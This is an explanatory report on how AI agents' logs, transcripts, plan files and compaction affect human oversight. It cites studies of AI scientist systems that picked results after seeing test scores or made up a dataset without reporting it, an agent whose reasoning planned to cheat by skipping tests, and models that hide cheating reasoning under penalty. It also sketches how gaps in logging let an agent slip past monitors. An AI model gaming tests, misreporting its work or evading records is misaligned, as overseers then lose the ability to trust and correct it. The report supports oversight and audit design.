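# Overwritten and Append-Only Records of AI Agents' Work as a Basis for Oversight

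## What agents write down and what overwriting removes

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps by calling tools, such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a web browser or a file editor. As it works, it leaves records, including a transcript of the run, plans, notes, changed files and log entries at the services it contacted. People who oversee agents depend on these records because an agent may take thousands of steps between a request and an answer, and nobody watches most of them.

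Some of these records are *append-only*, meaning that new entries leave existing ones unchanged, while others are *overwritten*, meaning that each new version replaces the last. The difference matters most for failed attempts and dropped plans, which tend to vanish from an overwritten record, whereas successful results usually survive in either kind. This loss is a problem for oversight because, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, two runs can produce identical final outputs even though one of them took unsafe steps along the way.

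### How a run proceeds

The model only turns text into more text. Software called the *harness* builds the model's input, runs its tool calls and usually writes the transcript. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request into a prompt, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs the call, appends the call and its result to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final message, which can take hundreds of passes for one user request.

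The growing prompt is the agent's working context. Every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle in one call. When the prompt gets too long for this window, the harness performs *compaction*, replacing the older part of the context with a shorter summary so that the run can continue.

The *transcript* is the step-by-step record of the run, with its inputs, reasoning text, tool calls and results. Early in a run it holds much the same text as the working context, so the two are easy to confuse, but they diverge at the first compaction. *Scaling Managed Agents*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes a hosted service that keeps an append-only log separate from the context, and warns that compacted messages "are recoverable only if they are stored". Even a carefully kept transcript can be incomplete. For example, Codex receives the model's reasoning as a short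 summary plus an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can decrypt. An agent's instructions also come partly from the harness, partly from the task and partly from the model's provider, so it can be hard to work out exactly what the agent saw, as Kirgis and colleagues note.

Agents also write for their own use. Codex has a tool for updating a plan. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can keep a to-do list whose items the model marks as started or finished, or deletes. According to Anthropic, its newer models work without a written list by default, so an overseer cannot count on finding one. A *scratchpad* is a file or text area where the agent keeps notes, plans or memory that it can edit. For memory files that outlast a session, Anthropic's *Memory tool* documentation says that the model requests that a file be created, edited, renamed or deleted, and the operator's own application carries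 out the request. The application could therefore save the old version before making each change.

| Record | Who writes it | Who can change it | What becomes of old content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working context | The harness, from text by the user, the model and the tools | The harness | Accumulates until compaction replaces it |
| Transcript | The harness | Anyone with write access to the place where the harness stores it | Usually accumulates |
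| Plan or to-do list | The agent, through a tool | The agent | Each update replaces the last |
| Scratchpad and memory files | The agent asks; the harness or application carries it out | The agent and the operator | The agent edits or deletes it |
| Files the agent works on | The agent, and anyone sharing the folder | The same people and programs | Edits replace it, unless something saves versions |
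| Logs of tools and servers | The tool or server | Its administrator | Usually accumulates until the administrator deletes it |

An operator should draw up this table for its own system, since systems vary more than the general version shows. Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) do this in *L3M* for a harness they built at Amazon. The agent writes to its workspace and its copy of its instructions, only the harness writes to the log of the run and the journal for undoing edits, and only a human can approve certain build files.

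### Twenty experiments and one plan file

Suppose a team asks an agent to find a training setting that raises a small image classifier's accuracy above its current 81 percent. The agent runs 20 experiments, each with a different setting, and after each one it rewrites its plan file with the best result so far and the next thing to try. Experiment 6 runs out of time and produces no score, experiment 14 reaches 84 percent, and the other 18 finish at 81 percent or below. The agent then tidies the plan file and reports the setting from experiment 14.

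| What happened | Plan file after the last rewrite | Append-only sequence of events |
|---|---|---|
| The team sets the goal | "Goal: beat 81%" | One entry with the goal, its author and the time |
| Experiments 1–5 and 7–13 miss | Nothing | A start entry and a result entry for each, with setting and score |
| Experiment 6 times out | Nothing | A start entry, then a timeout entry |
| Experiment 14 reaches 84% | "Best: no. 14, 84%" | A start entry and a result entry |
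| Experiments 15–20 miss | Nothing | A start entry and a result entry for each |
| The agent rewrites its plan 20 times | The latest text | Twenty entries, each with the full new text |
| The agent reports | "Status: done" | An entry with the report and a pointer to the result behind it |

The plan file contains nothing false, but it includes only the setting that worked. The recorded events also include the other nineteen of the twenty tries, all failures. Readers need that context because a lucky score is much more likely in twenty tries than in one. An agent can remove it through ordinary tidying, without meaning to hide anything.

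*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) offers a usable pattern for entries, in which each event has an identifier, a type, its content, the actor that produced it, a pointer to the event that caused it, and a time. A reader can follow these pointers back from the report to the result of experiment 14 and then to the goal. *ESAA* (2026), a design for software-writing agents, has separate event types for opened attempts, expired attempts and rejected outputs, so a failure gets its own entry. One of its case studies, though, cut the list of types from fifteen to five, on the reasoning that readers could infer the internal steps from the entries for claiming and completing a task. This works for tasks that finish, but experiment 6 would have left a claim with no completion, and a reader could not tell a timeout from a crash or a lost entry. Append-only storage does not help with events that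 have no defined entry.

### Why agents overwrite at all

An agent's notes take up context when it reads them, so a plan file with twenty superseded plans would crowd out material the agent needs for its next step. Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the main memory file at the start of a session, whichever comes first. If an agent added each new note at the bottom of that file, Claude Code would eventually stop loading the newest ones.

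The harness in Codex sends the whole history again with every model call, so, as Bolin concedes, the total amount of data sent grows with the square of the number of calls. The provider can reuse earlier computation, so that the computation needed to run the model grows only roughly linearly, but this works only when the new prompt begins with exactly the same text as the old one. Codex's developers therefore prefer to append a message when a setting changes during a run, instead of editing an earlier message. Appending saves computation in this way until the context window fills and the harness has to cut some of the history.

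A clean current state also seems to make agents work better. Anthropic says that clearing stale content improves performance because the model focuses on what is relevant. In its memory documentation, it suggests telling an agent with messy notes to keep them "up-to-date, coherent and organized" and delete files it no longer needs. The memory tool's standard instruction also warns the model that its context might disappear at any moment. Notes written under those instructions are for whoever continues the task, and there's no reason to expect them to serve an auditor as well.

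Overwriting a working file loses no history if the earlier versions are kept elsewhere, and often they are. When the agent rewrites its plan through a file-editing tool, the tool call contains the new text, so a transcript that keeps the call keeps that version. Changes to Claude Code's to-do list appear in the message stream in the same way. Claude Code also takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, although Anthropic cautions that snapshots cannot cover changes to remote databases or deployed services. But if the agent rewrites the plan by running a script from the shell, the transcript may hold only the command that started the script, without the text that the script wrote.

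*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that the harness log a pointer to the full transcript, and a fingerprint of it, each time it compacts the context. At 512 bytes each, a thousand such entries in a run take up about half a megabyte, not counting the stored content they point to.

A few designs make the log primary. Nakajima observes that most agent frameworks write the log as a by-product of the computation. In his system, as in *Springdrift* (2026), software computes the current state by replaying an append-only log from the beginning. Eisenach and colleagues compute the model's working context from a log in the same way. After compaction the model sees the summary, but the original messages stay in the log, and rewinding an agent to an earlier step adds an entry and erases nothing. For the twenty experiments, software would compute the plan file by replaying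 all the rewrites, and a reader could stop the replay after the thirteenth to see what the agent planned before its lucky run. An event missing from such a log is also missing from the state the agent works with, so some omissions should show up as malfunctions.

### Four properties that a record can have or lack

Vendors often describe their logs as "complete and tamper-proof", which *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists among six claims operators commonly make. The phrase conflates separate properties. A record is *complete* if it has an entry for every event it is supposed to cover. It has *order* if a reader can tell the sequence and times of the events. It has *integrity* if nobody has changed or removed an entry since the recorder wrote it. It is *truthful* if its entries match what happened. A record can have any three of these properties without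 the fourth. Append-only storage protects integrity and helps with order, but it does nothing to make a record complete or truthful.

The entries in a record can be true, in sequence and unaltered while others are missing, and examining the surviving entries will not reveal the gap. *Hearsay* (2026), a study of the records that harnesses write, includes an unmodified run of SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness. A separate ledger outside the harness held all four messages of the run, but the harness's own record held only the last two. Financial auditors have long tested separately whether recorded events occurred and whether all events were recorded, and Zhao and colleagues apply this distinction to agents. In their constructed example, a signed agent log passes every check and lists three emails, while the mail gateway recorded four. For the twenty experiments, an investigator could compare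 the agent's transcript with the computing cluster's job list.

A record can contain all twenty results, accurate and unaltered, and still lose their order if it has no times or sequence numbers. The investigator then cannot tell whether the agent chose its test images before or after it saw the scores, and so whether it tested the setting or picked images that made the setting look good. Time stamps alone may not show the order of events when experiments run in parallel, because a recorder writes entries in the order it receives them. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) therefore numbers every event and allows a tag for those that ran concurrently, so that readers do not mistake order of arrival for cause and effect.

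A log can lose its integrity and still be complete, ordered and true. Suppose a logging bug garbled the setting for experiment 11, and an engineer corrected the line by hand a week later. The log is now accurate, but it has been altered. The team can detect such an edit with a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from data. SHA-256, a standard method, reduces a file of any size to 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same 32 bytes, changing one character gives different ones, and nobody can feasibly construct another file that matches. If the team records the log's hash when the run ends and recomputes it a month later, a match means that the log is unchanged.

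A mismatch between the log and its noted hash shows only that something changed. The engineer's honest repair causes a mismatch just as a forgery would, so the right practice in an append-only record is to leave the garbled line alone and add a correcting entry after it. The noted hash must also be kept out of reach of anyone who might alter the log, since they could otherwise replace it with a hash of the altered version. Hash chains and outside copies build on this idea.

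Storage can do less to make a record truthful than to secure its other properties. Suppose the classifier in experiment 14 scored 79 percent, but the agent wrote 84 in its results file and the harness copied that number into the log as the score. The log is wrong even though it has an entry for every event, in the right order, and nobody has changed it since. *AuditWeave* (2026), a design for tamper-evident audit trails (ones in which later changes are detectable), states that its guarantee does not extend "to whether the recording faithfully reflected the world". Bindschaedler and colleagues likewise promise nothing about the truth of new entries once an attacker controls the machine that writes them. Careful wording of entries helps somewhat. The entry "The agent wrote 84 to its results file" would have been true, and the investigator could have seen from it that the number came from the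 agent.

### Reading now and reading later

A *monitor* is a person or program that reads an agent's work while it is under way. An *investigator* reconstructs afterwards what the agent did and why. According to *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a monitor can watch and block actions, but only those that pass through the monitored system. An investigator can combine surviving evidence from many systems, but cannot recreate evidence that nobody captured.

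The tidy plan file is useful to a monitor because it is short and current, and the monitor may have little time to read before deciding whether to let the next experiment start. The monitor loses no information to overwriting as long as it reads every version. If it reads the file only after every fifth experiment, it sees four of the twenty plans.

The investigator arrives after the last rewrite, perhaps after people with a stake in the outcome have had access to the files for months. The investigator therefore needs the old versions, their order and some assurance that nobody has edited them. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that queries customer records and sends an email. The agent had first tried to send a different email, which a policy check blocked, and a person had then approved a second attempt with modified content. A monitor could have seen the block as it happened,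 but an investigator whose record contains only the query and the final email cannot tell whether the agent did the job cleanly or retried until it got around the policy.

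## Deciding what to record so that abandoned attempts stay visible

The number of attempts behind a success changes what the success is worth. Suppose that none of the twenty settings in the classifier example improves the classifier at all, but each experiment still has a 5 percent chance of producing a score that looks like an improvement. Each experiment then has a 0.95 chance of avoiding a false positive. If the experiments are independent, the chance that all twenty avoid one is 0.95 multiplied by itself twenty times, or about 0.36. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore

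1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64.

So the agent would have a success to report 64 percent of the time, even though it had found nothing. A false success becomes more likely than not after fourteen tries.

A reader who knows the number of tries can correct for it. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by that number. With twenty tries, each result would have to meet a threshold of 0.25 percent instead of 5 percent, which keeps the chance of any false positive just under 5 percent. Real experiments often share training data and test images, so they aren't independent, and 64 percent usually overstates the chance of a false positive. The correction is still valid in that case, though a little strict. But a reader who has only the line "Best: no. 14, 84%" can't apply it, because the line doesn't give the total number of tries.

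### What an auditor finds with and without the logs

The most direct evidence on this comes from *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025), a Carnegie Mellon University study of "AI scientist" systems, agents that carry a research project from the first idea to a finished paper. The study tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four failings: choosing unsuitable benchmarks, leaking test data into training, misusing metrics, and picking the best result after seeing the test scores.

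The task was invented so that neither system could have met it in its training data. Each item is a row of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule determines whether a row is accepted or rejected. For example, a rule might require exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. The system has to develop a method that learns the rule from labelled examples.

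To test whether the systems favour easy benchmarks, the researchers built 20 datasets of rising difficulty, gave them random five-letter names, shuffled the list for every run and asked each system to choose four. Beside each name they put an invented "best score so far", which was higher for easier datasets. Agent Laboratory made a choice in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82.4 percent of those it took the first four on the list. The AI Scientist v2 named datasets in only 350 of 1,000 research plans, and 47.1 percent of its choices fell in the easiest of five difficulty tiers. When the prompt left out the scores, that share was 18.0 percent, about what chance would give.

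To catch data leakage, the researchers flipped the labels of 20 or 30 percent of the test items, so that a method without leakage should score no more than about 80 or 70 percent, respectively. Neither system peeked at the test data, but two of Agent Laboratory's 20 runs and five of The AI Scientist v2's 20 used only part of the supplied data or made up a dataset. Three of those runs ended with a test score of 100 percent. The logs of one Agent Laboratory run record that the system made up a dataset to speed up prototyping, but the finished paper doesn't mention the substitution.

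To test how agents choose metrics, Luo and colleagues defined two equally reasonable accuracy scores, one giving extra weight to rows with many shapes and the other to rows with many colours. They corrupted the test labels so that one score came out lower. Agent Laboratory used only the shape-weighted score in all 20 runs where the prompt listed it first, including the ten where it was the lower score. When the colour-weighted score came first, the agent used both in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist v2 used neither in 16 of its 40 runs and substituted other measures, such as training loss. The researchers found these choices arbitrary but saw no sign of deliberate misuse.

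Post-hoc selection is the failing most relevant to abandoned attempts. Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 both produce several candidate experiments and use an internal scoring step to decide which one to carry forward. The researchers collected sets of five candidates that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores, then reversed only the test scores. A sound procedure keeps test scores out of this decision, so the reversal should have made no difference. The AI Scientist v2 never picked the candidate with the worst training and validation results in 200 trials with the original scores, but picked it in 49 percent of 200 trials with the reversed scores. Agent Laboratory's rate of picking that candidate rose from 1 to 10 percent, while its rate of picking the candidate with the best training and validation results fell from 78.5 to 43.5 percent. These figures measure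 how much test scores sway the choice, not how often either system has published an inferior method because of it.

Finally, the researchers tested whether an auditor, Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect the failings. For each failing, it judged 200 projects, half of which had the failing, so guessing would give 50 percent accuracy. It judged each project once from the finished paper alone and once from the paper together with the logs and the generated code.

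| Failing | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code | Share of failings caught with logs and code | False alarms with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Misused metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

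The auditor did no better than chance when it saw only the paper. With logs and code, it caught 67 percent of post-hoc selection cases, up from 32 percent, and its false-alarm rate barely changed. That's a large gain, but a false-alarm rate of 30 percent is still a serious problem when failings are rare. If 100 of 1,000 projects had a failing, the auditor would catch 78 of them but also flag 270 of the 900 sound projects, so fewer than a quarter of its flags would be correct. A person would have to check each flag against the record.

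The study has other limits. The auditor received logs and code together, so the experiment can't separate their contributions, and leakage is often visible in code. Some failings were too rare in the real projects, so the researchers inserted them by hand. For data leakage, they changed the code and then altered the logs to match, which guaranteed that the logs contained evidence of it. An agent in ordinary use might cause the same problem without leaving a trace in the log. The study also covers only two systems, one family of tasks and one auditor model from 2025.

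### Evidence that is present but scattered

A newer experiment used much stronger auditors. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, describe a research agent built at Stanford that saves its state at every step. They gave the same problem, classifying variable stars, to DiscoveryAgent, to an AI scientist called Kosmos, and to a general coding agent running in a loop. They then took 50 claims from each system's final report and altered 25 to make the results look better. An auditor had to find the altered claims using the report and whatever records the system had left.

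The measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of altered claims the auditor caught with the share of its flags that were correct. A perfect auditor scores 1, and flagging all 50 claims would score 0.67. An auditor based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's records, but between 0.135 and 0.315 on the three systems with the report alone. So the much stronger auditor model did not make up for missing records.

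Auditors scored lower on the records of the other two systems, even though those records contained the evidence. Only three of six auditors noticed that a coverage figure in a claim checked against Kosmos's records had been changed from 44.3 to 58.7 percent, because the relevant summary pointed to another file for the true number. All three auditors of the coding agent's records missed the removal of a warning that the agent had chosen and evaluated its model on the same validation data. The evidence for that warning was spread across several experiments with no links between them. Two of nine audits missed inflated scores for rare star types because the summaries mixed figures from different versions of the model.

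Queen and colleagues were testing their own system with deliberately altered claims, so the exact scores may not carry over to ordinary errors. DiscoveryAgent did keep its lead after they adjusted for the possibility that the planted errors in the other systems' reports were harder to spot. Even if the ranking doesn't hold, the individual misses suggest that each reported number should point to the attempt that produced it, and that each score should include the model version it belongs to.

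A small study with people supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Eight machine-learning researchers had an hour to find errors in an agent-written paper containing 36 planted ones. The four who had only the paper and code found an average of 0.25 planted errors each, compared with 3.5 for the four who also had the saved steps and an AI auditor to search them. But the first group was not allowed to use AI tools, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the records rather than the AI help.

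DiscoveryAgent's way of saving its work also helps keep abandoned plans visible. When a scientist chooses the next hypothesis, the system saves the list of candidates along with the choice. It saves each round's report before and after merging it into the agent's long-term memory, a step that prunes repetition. It also keeps the code folder in Git, a program that stores successive versions of files, and labels each saved version with the round and query that produced it. In an earlier run on a different task, predicting the effects of protein mutations, the agent used stored predictions that came from a download of held-out test data. An auditor used these records to trace the predictions to the download and identify the round in which it happened. The team went back to the state saved before that round, tightened the restrictions and ran the rest again.

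### What counts as one attempt

A finished set of outputs can leave out many failed attempts. *PosterHarness* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses an image model to turn scientific papers into posters, and presents 12 accepted posters for 12 papers. The run logs list 22 attempts: 12 successes, 8 failures and 2 that the software skipped or filled from saved results.

The logs also record why jobs failed. In seven of the eight failed jobs, a figure slot had the wrong shape or position, and in six the slot failed a visual check. One job had a backend or account error. The categories overlap because a job could fail for several reasons, but a reader can still use them to tell whether a model didn't follow instructions or a server went down, which a bare "failed" would not show.

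However, the figure of 22 counts jobs, and one job can contain many tries. The tool requests two candidate images per generation and can regenerate a rejected template for up to two rounds. To know how often the image model gets a layout right, someone would need the number of images. An operator should therefore decide in advance what counts as an attempt, and choose the smallest unit whose result someone could select or discard.

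A transcript of a coding agent's tool calls can easily miss abandoned attempts. An agent could write a script that trains twenty classifiers and saves only the best, then run it with one shell command. The transcript would show a single run and one good score. One way to keep the other nineteen visible is to have the training program log the start and end of each experiment. Another is to put the test labels behind a scoring service that logs every request, so that the agent can't get a score without leaving a record.

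Attempts can also disappear between runs. If a person starts the agent five times and keeps only the transcript of the fifth run, that transcript may be complete and still omit most of the attempts. If the operator assigns the whole task an identifier before the first run and attaches it to every run, attempts can be counted across restarts.

### The fields to record

Two proposals detail what a record of agent activity should contain. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) starts from the possible causes of an incident and works out what information an investigator would need to test each one. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to list what reports of security incidents should cover. Both rest on expert reasoning, and neither measures which fields help investigators. Pustozerova and colleagues note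 that the EU's AI Act requires logging but doesn't prescribe specific fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation.

Combined with the lessons from the experiments above, the proposals give this list:

| Field | What to record | What a reader can then tell |
|---|---|---|
| Task, run and parent run | Identifiers for the overall task, this run, and the run or request that started it | How many tries belong to one result |
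| Attempt and retry | A number assigned before the attempt starts, and the earlier attempt it repeats, if any | Whether a success came first or tenth |
| Start and end | Both times, plus a sequence number | What the agent could have known when it acted |
| Versions | Model, settings, standing instructions, harness and tools | Whether something changed between tries |
| Inputs | Everything that each component received, in the form it received it | What the model had in front of it |
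| Outputs | Everything that each component produced, including reasoning text and refusals | Which plans and actions it proposed |
| Tool calls and results | Exact arguments, the complete result and any error | What the agent did, and what came back |
| Status and cause | Finished, failed, timed out, blocked, cancelled or skipped, with the reason | Why an attempt produced nothing |
| File versions | Each version of every file that the agent can write | What the notes, code or data contained at each step |
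| Authority | The person or agent behind the request, the identity used and any approval | Whether the agent had permission |

"Each component" covers more than the main model. A harness may include filters that screen incoming text, code that trims long results, a second model that judges the main model's answers, and other agents that handle parts of the task. Ezell and colleagues recommend logging the inputs and outputs of each, because an incident can start in any of them. Their example is a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because it never sees all the error messages in the terminal. The record needs both the terminal's full output and the trimmed version the agent saw, because the full output alone would make the agent look careless and the trimmed version alone would leave out the error messages it missed.

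Ezell and colleagues want developers to record details of a tool's state before, during and after an agent uses it, such as the contents of a shopping cart. Without them, the command "place order" doesn't show what the agent ordered. Similarly, a record of a browser agent's click at certain screen coordinates is nearly useless unless it also identifies the button there. Pustozerova and colleagues ask for records of both the tools available to an agent and the tools it used, since these may differ. The same goes for the autonomy that the designers intended and the autonomy that the agent had in practice. If an agent was designed to need approval for each purchase but someone had switched the approval step off, the design document would mislead an investigator.

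Pustozerova and colleagues list authentication tokens, the secret strings that give an agent access to a service, among the things to document. If the log stored the strings, anyone who could read it could use them. An identifier for each token is enough to show which one the agent used. Ezell and colleagues also ask for a description of what the agent was probably trying to achieve with each tool call. That can help, but it's an interpretation, so it belongs in a later note with its own author and date, separate from the entry for the call.

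Files that the agent can write deserve the most attention because the agent can overwrite them. Pustozerova and colleagues say that an operator should record memory and external data sources by version number, or in full if no versions exist or the agent can write to them. They also want a log of both reads and writes. Suppose a malicious web page gets an agent to save a harmful instruction in its notes. Three weeks later the agent reads the note, emails a customer list to a stranger, and then deletes the instruction from the file. The current notes no longer contain the instruction, so an investigator needs the old version, the log entry for the write that introduced it, and the log entry for the read just before the email.

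An operator can capture most versions of an agent's files by comparing its writable folders before and after every tool call. The harness hashes each file and stores a copy of any file whose hash has changed. This catches changes a script makes even when the new text doesn't appear in the transcript. Unchanged files take up only the space for their hashes. If a script rewrites a file fifty times within one command, however, the harness saves only the last version. Where the intermediate versions matter, the script or the file system has to save them.

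The list should include files that people don't usually think of as notes, such as test scripts and the agent's own instructions. If an agent can edit these, it can change what a result of "84 percent" means or change the rules for its next run.

A record this full will contain personal data and trade secrets. Ezell and colleagues therefore separate the complete log, which the developer holds for investigators, from a redacted version that goes into an incident report. How long to keep the complete log is a separate decision.

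### A sample record

Here is an entry for experiment 6 of the twenty, the one that ran out of time. The agent started each experiment as a separate run. The values are invented, and the hashes are shortened.

```
entry:             47
event:             attempt ended
task:              classifier-search
run:               exp-06
parent run:        main-01
attempt:           6
retry of:          none
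start entry:       41
started:           2026-12-01 10:14:07 UTC
ended:             2026-12-01 11:14:07 UTC
acting for:        vision team, request 88
identity used:     cluster-key-3
approval:          not required
model:             example-model, version 2026-11-09
settings:          temperature 1.0
instructions:      version 14, hash 5be1...
harness:           version 3.2.0
model input:       full text stored, hash a91c...
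model output:      full text stored, hash 20fe...
reasoning text:    provider's summary only, hash e3b8...
tool:              shell
call:              python train.py --rate 0.3 --seed 6
full result:       18,402 lines stored, hash c07d...
result to model:   last 200 lines, hash 77a9...
status:            timed out
cause:             harness limit of 3,600 seconds
score:             none
files changed:     logs/exp-06.txt
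                   before: did not exist
                   after:  full text stored, hash 4d12...
```

The harness wrote entry 41 before it ran the command. If the machine had crashed during the run, entry 47 wouldn't exist, but entry 41 would still show that a sixth attempt had begun. The harness should always assign an attempt number before it has a result, because otherwise a crash could leave the attempt uncounted.

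The score is "none" rather than zero because nobody knows how the setting performed, and a zero would lower an average and suggest that it performed terribly. The cause is a limit in the harness, so the setting might have worked with more time. If the agent tries it again, the new entry gets its own attempt number and has "6" in the retry field.

When the agent next rewrites its plan file, the harness adds another entry with the old and new versions. When the agent reports that experiment 14 succeeded, the entry for that report should point to attempt 14 and record that 20 attempts were started, of which 19 have scores and 1 timed out. A reader can check these numbers by listing every start entry under "classifier-search".

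### How far to trust reasoning text

The sample entry has a separate line for reasoning text, the working-out that many models write before they act. This text is worth keeping because it's often the only place where an abandoned plan appears. If an agent considers deleting a failing test but decides against it, no tool call will show the idea. Ezell and colleagues cite an evaluation of an OpenAI agent whose reasoning text contained a plan to cheat by skipping unit tests (small automatic checks on code). In their scheme, reasoning text can help an investigator with all three kinds of cause: how developers built the system, the circumstances in which it ran, and errors in how the agent handled the task.

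But the model produces the text just as it produces its other outputs, and the text may not match the process that led to the action. Ezell and colleagues cite earlier research that found such mismatches, as well as evidence that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can lead it to hide the behaviour.

Such a penalty can also mislead a monitor. If a developer penalises every mention of a shortcut in a model's reasoning text, the model may keep taking shortcuts but stop writing about them. A monitor that counts shortcuts in that text would then wrongly report a big improvement.

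So an investigator should treat reasoning text much like a witness statement and check it against the tool calls and file versions. Suppose the reasoning before experiment 14 contains the sentence "I'll swap in the easier test images", and the file versions show new images a minute later. The two records match, and the text suggests a likely motive. If the text instead mentions the standard images while the file versions show a swap, the investigator should rely on the file versions. If the text doesn't mention images, that is weak evidence that the agent left them unchanged, and weaker still if training has penalised the model for what it writes in its reasoning.

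The entry should also state whether its reasoning text is the full text or a summary. Some providers supply the full text, while others supply only a readable summary, as OpenAI does for Codex. A summary may leave out the one sentence about test images, and an investigator who mistakes the summary for the full text could conclude that the agent never considered a swap.

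## Checking what current agent tools keep and what they discard

Few teams write their own harness, so most get whatever record their agent tool keeps by default. Defaults change between releases, and settings can differ between machines. An operator should therefore test a tool before relying on its records.

### A test for any agent tool

In each of the first three steps below, the operator plants a different made-up phrase, such as "copper heron 1", and later searches for it in everything the tool has stored.

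1. Give the agent a task in which one attempt is sure to fail, such as a training run with a ten-second time limit. The command prints the first phrase before the limit stops it.
2. Have the agent write a plan containing the second phrase. Then have it replace the plan twice, once with its file-editing tool and once with a script that it runs from the shell.
3. Have the agent start a sub-agent, a second agent that does part of the task in its own context. The sub-agent reads a file containing the third phrase and reports only how many lines the file has.
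4. State an arbitrary rule, such as "never save reports in the folder called drafts". Force a compaction, then ask for a report in that folder.
5. Rewind the session to an earlier point, if the tool allows it, and continue in a different direction.
6. Close the tool, resume the session and finish the task.
7. Start the tool again after the date on which it should delete old records. Setting the shortest retention period on a test machine shortens the wait.

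The operator copies the tool's data folder after every step. If a phrase is missing, the tool either never stored it in readable form or has since removed it. Comparing the copies also tests whether a file is append-only. In an append-only file, each older copy exactly matches the beginning of the newer one, so any mismatch means that the tool rewrote something. A tool can pass this test and still rewrite its files in situations that the test didn't include.

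### What Claude Code leaves on disk

Claude Code saves each session to a file on the user's machine as it works, according to Anthropic's *Manage sessions*. Each line is an object in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data, and can hold a message, a tool call, a tool's result or a record of a request to the model. The file can also include the standing instructions, the tool definitions and the instruction files that Claude Code loaded, so it covers much of the field list in the previous section.

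By default, Claude Code deletes these files after 30 days. The `cleanupPeriodDays` setting changes the period, with a minimum of one day. Some users learn about the default only after their files have been deleted. In *I investigated the storage location and retention period (cleanupPeriodDays) of Claude Code*, the developer tsukuboshi (2026) reports looking for old conversations and finding that everything older than a month was gone.

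Thirty days isn't a reliable maximum either. According to Anthropic, Claude Code keeps sessions from its desktop app indefinitely unless someone sets a limit, doesn't delete the agent's memory files, and pauses the clean-up when it can't safely determine the retention period. A user can also delete a project's transcripts at any time with one command.

A user can also stop Claude Code from writing transcripts, either with an environment variable (a setting that a program reads when it starts) or with an option for a single non-interactive run. A missing transcript may therefore mean that the run was never recorded, rather than that someone deleted the file. Another setting limits the size of a non-interactive run's transcript. An operator who needs complete transcripts should check whether they have been turned off or limited in size. Claude Code can also run a script when a session ends,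 which could copy the transcript elsewhere, although a crash might prevent the script from running.

Each sub-agent has its own transcript. Anthropic explains that a sub-agent's tool calls and their results stay inside it, and only its final message returns to the agent that started it. In step 3 of the test, the third phrase should therefore appear in the sub-agent's file but not in the main transcript. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* gives the location of these files, which follow the same 30-day rule. By default, a sub-agent can start its own sub-agents, up to three layers below the main conversation.

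Someone who archives only the main transcript could therefore lose most of the failed attempts. Suppose the main agent delegates the twenty experiments to a sub-agent, and a server error cuts the sub-agent off before it writes any text. The main agent then receives an error message, and the experiments appear only in the sub-agent's file. Even when the sub-agent finishes its report, the main agent can receive a slightly different version, because Claude Code inserts backslashes into text that imitates its own messages and may add a warning line.

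Rewinding depends on a separate set of file snapshots. Claude Code makes a checkpoint before each user prompt and keeps the snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session. If the team makes one request and the agent then runs all twenty experiments, Claude Code makes only one checkpoint, before the first experiment, and the snapshots include none of the intermediate plans. The snapshots also don't capture changes made by shell commands or most edits by sub-agents. Anthropic recommends version control for permanent history.

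A user can branch a session to try another approach without losing the first. Claude Code copies the conversation into a new file and leaves the original unchanged. But if a sub-agent is still running in the background when the user branches, its output goes to the new branch, so an investigator needs both files to follow work that began in the first. If a user opens one session in two terminals, messages from both are interleaved in one transcript.

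### What happens at a compaction

When the context approaches a set limit, measured in tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), the harness prompts a model to summarise the older messages. It then builds a new context from the standing instructions, the summary and usually some recent material, from which the agent continues. If the context fills up again, the harness has the previous summary summarised along with the newer messages, so this process can't restore anything the first summary left out.

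Claude Code also rereads up to five files after a compaction, choosing the most recently modified of those it had read or edited. If a file is longer than 5,000 tokens, the agent gets only its location. Anthropic warns that compaction replaces rules tied to particular folders or file types with a summary, along with the rest of the conversation, and advises users to use the project's main instruction file for any rule that must persist.

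The transcript keeps more than the context does. When a user summarises part of a conversation from the rewind menu, the original messages stay in the transcript. Resuming a compacted session loads the last summary and the messages it didn't cover, but not the messages it summarised. In sub-agent files, Claude Code also adds a line marking the compaction, with its trigger and the number of tokens in the context beforehand. These markers help an investigator work out which parts of the transcript the agent could still see at a given step.

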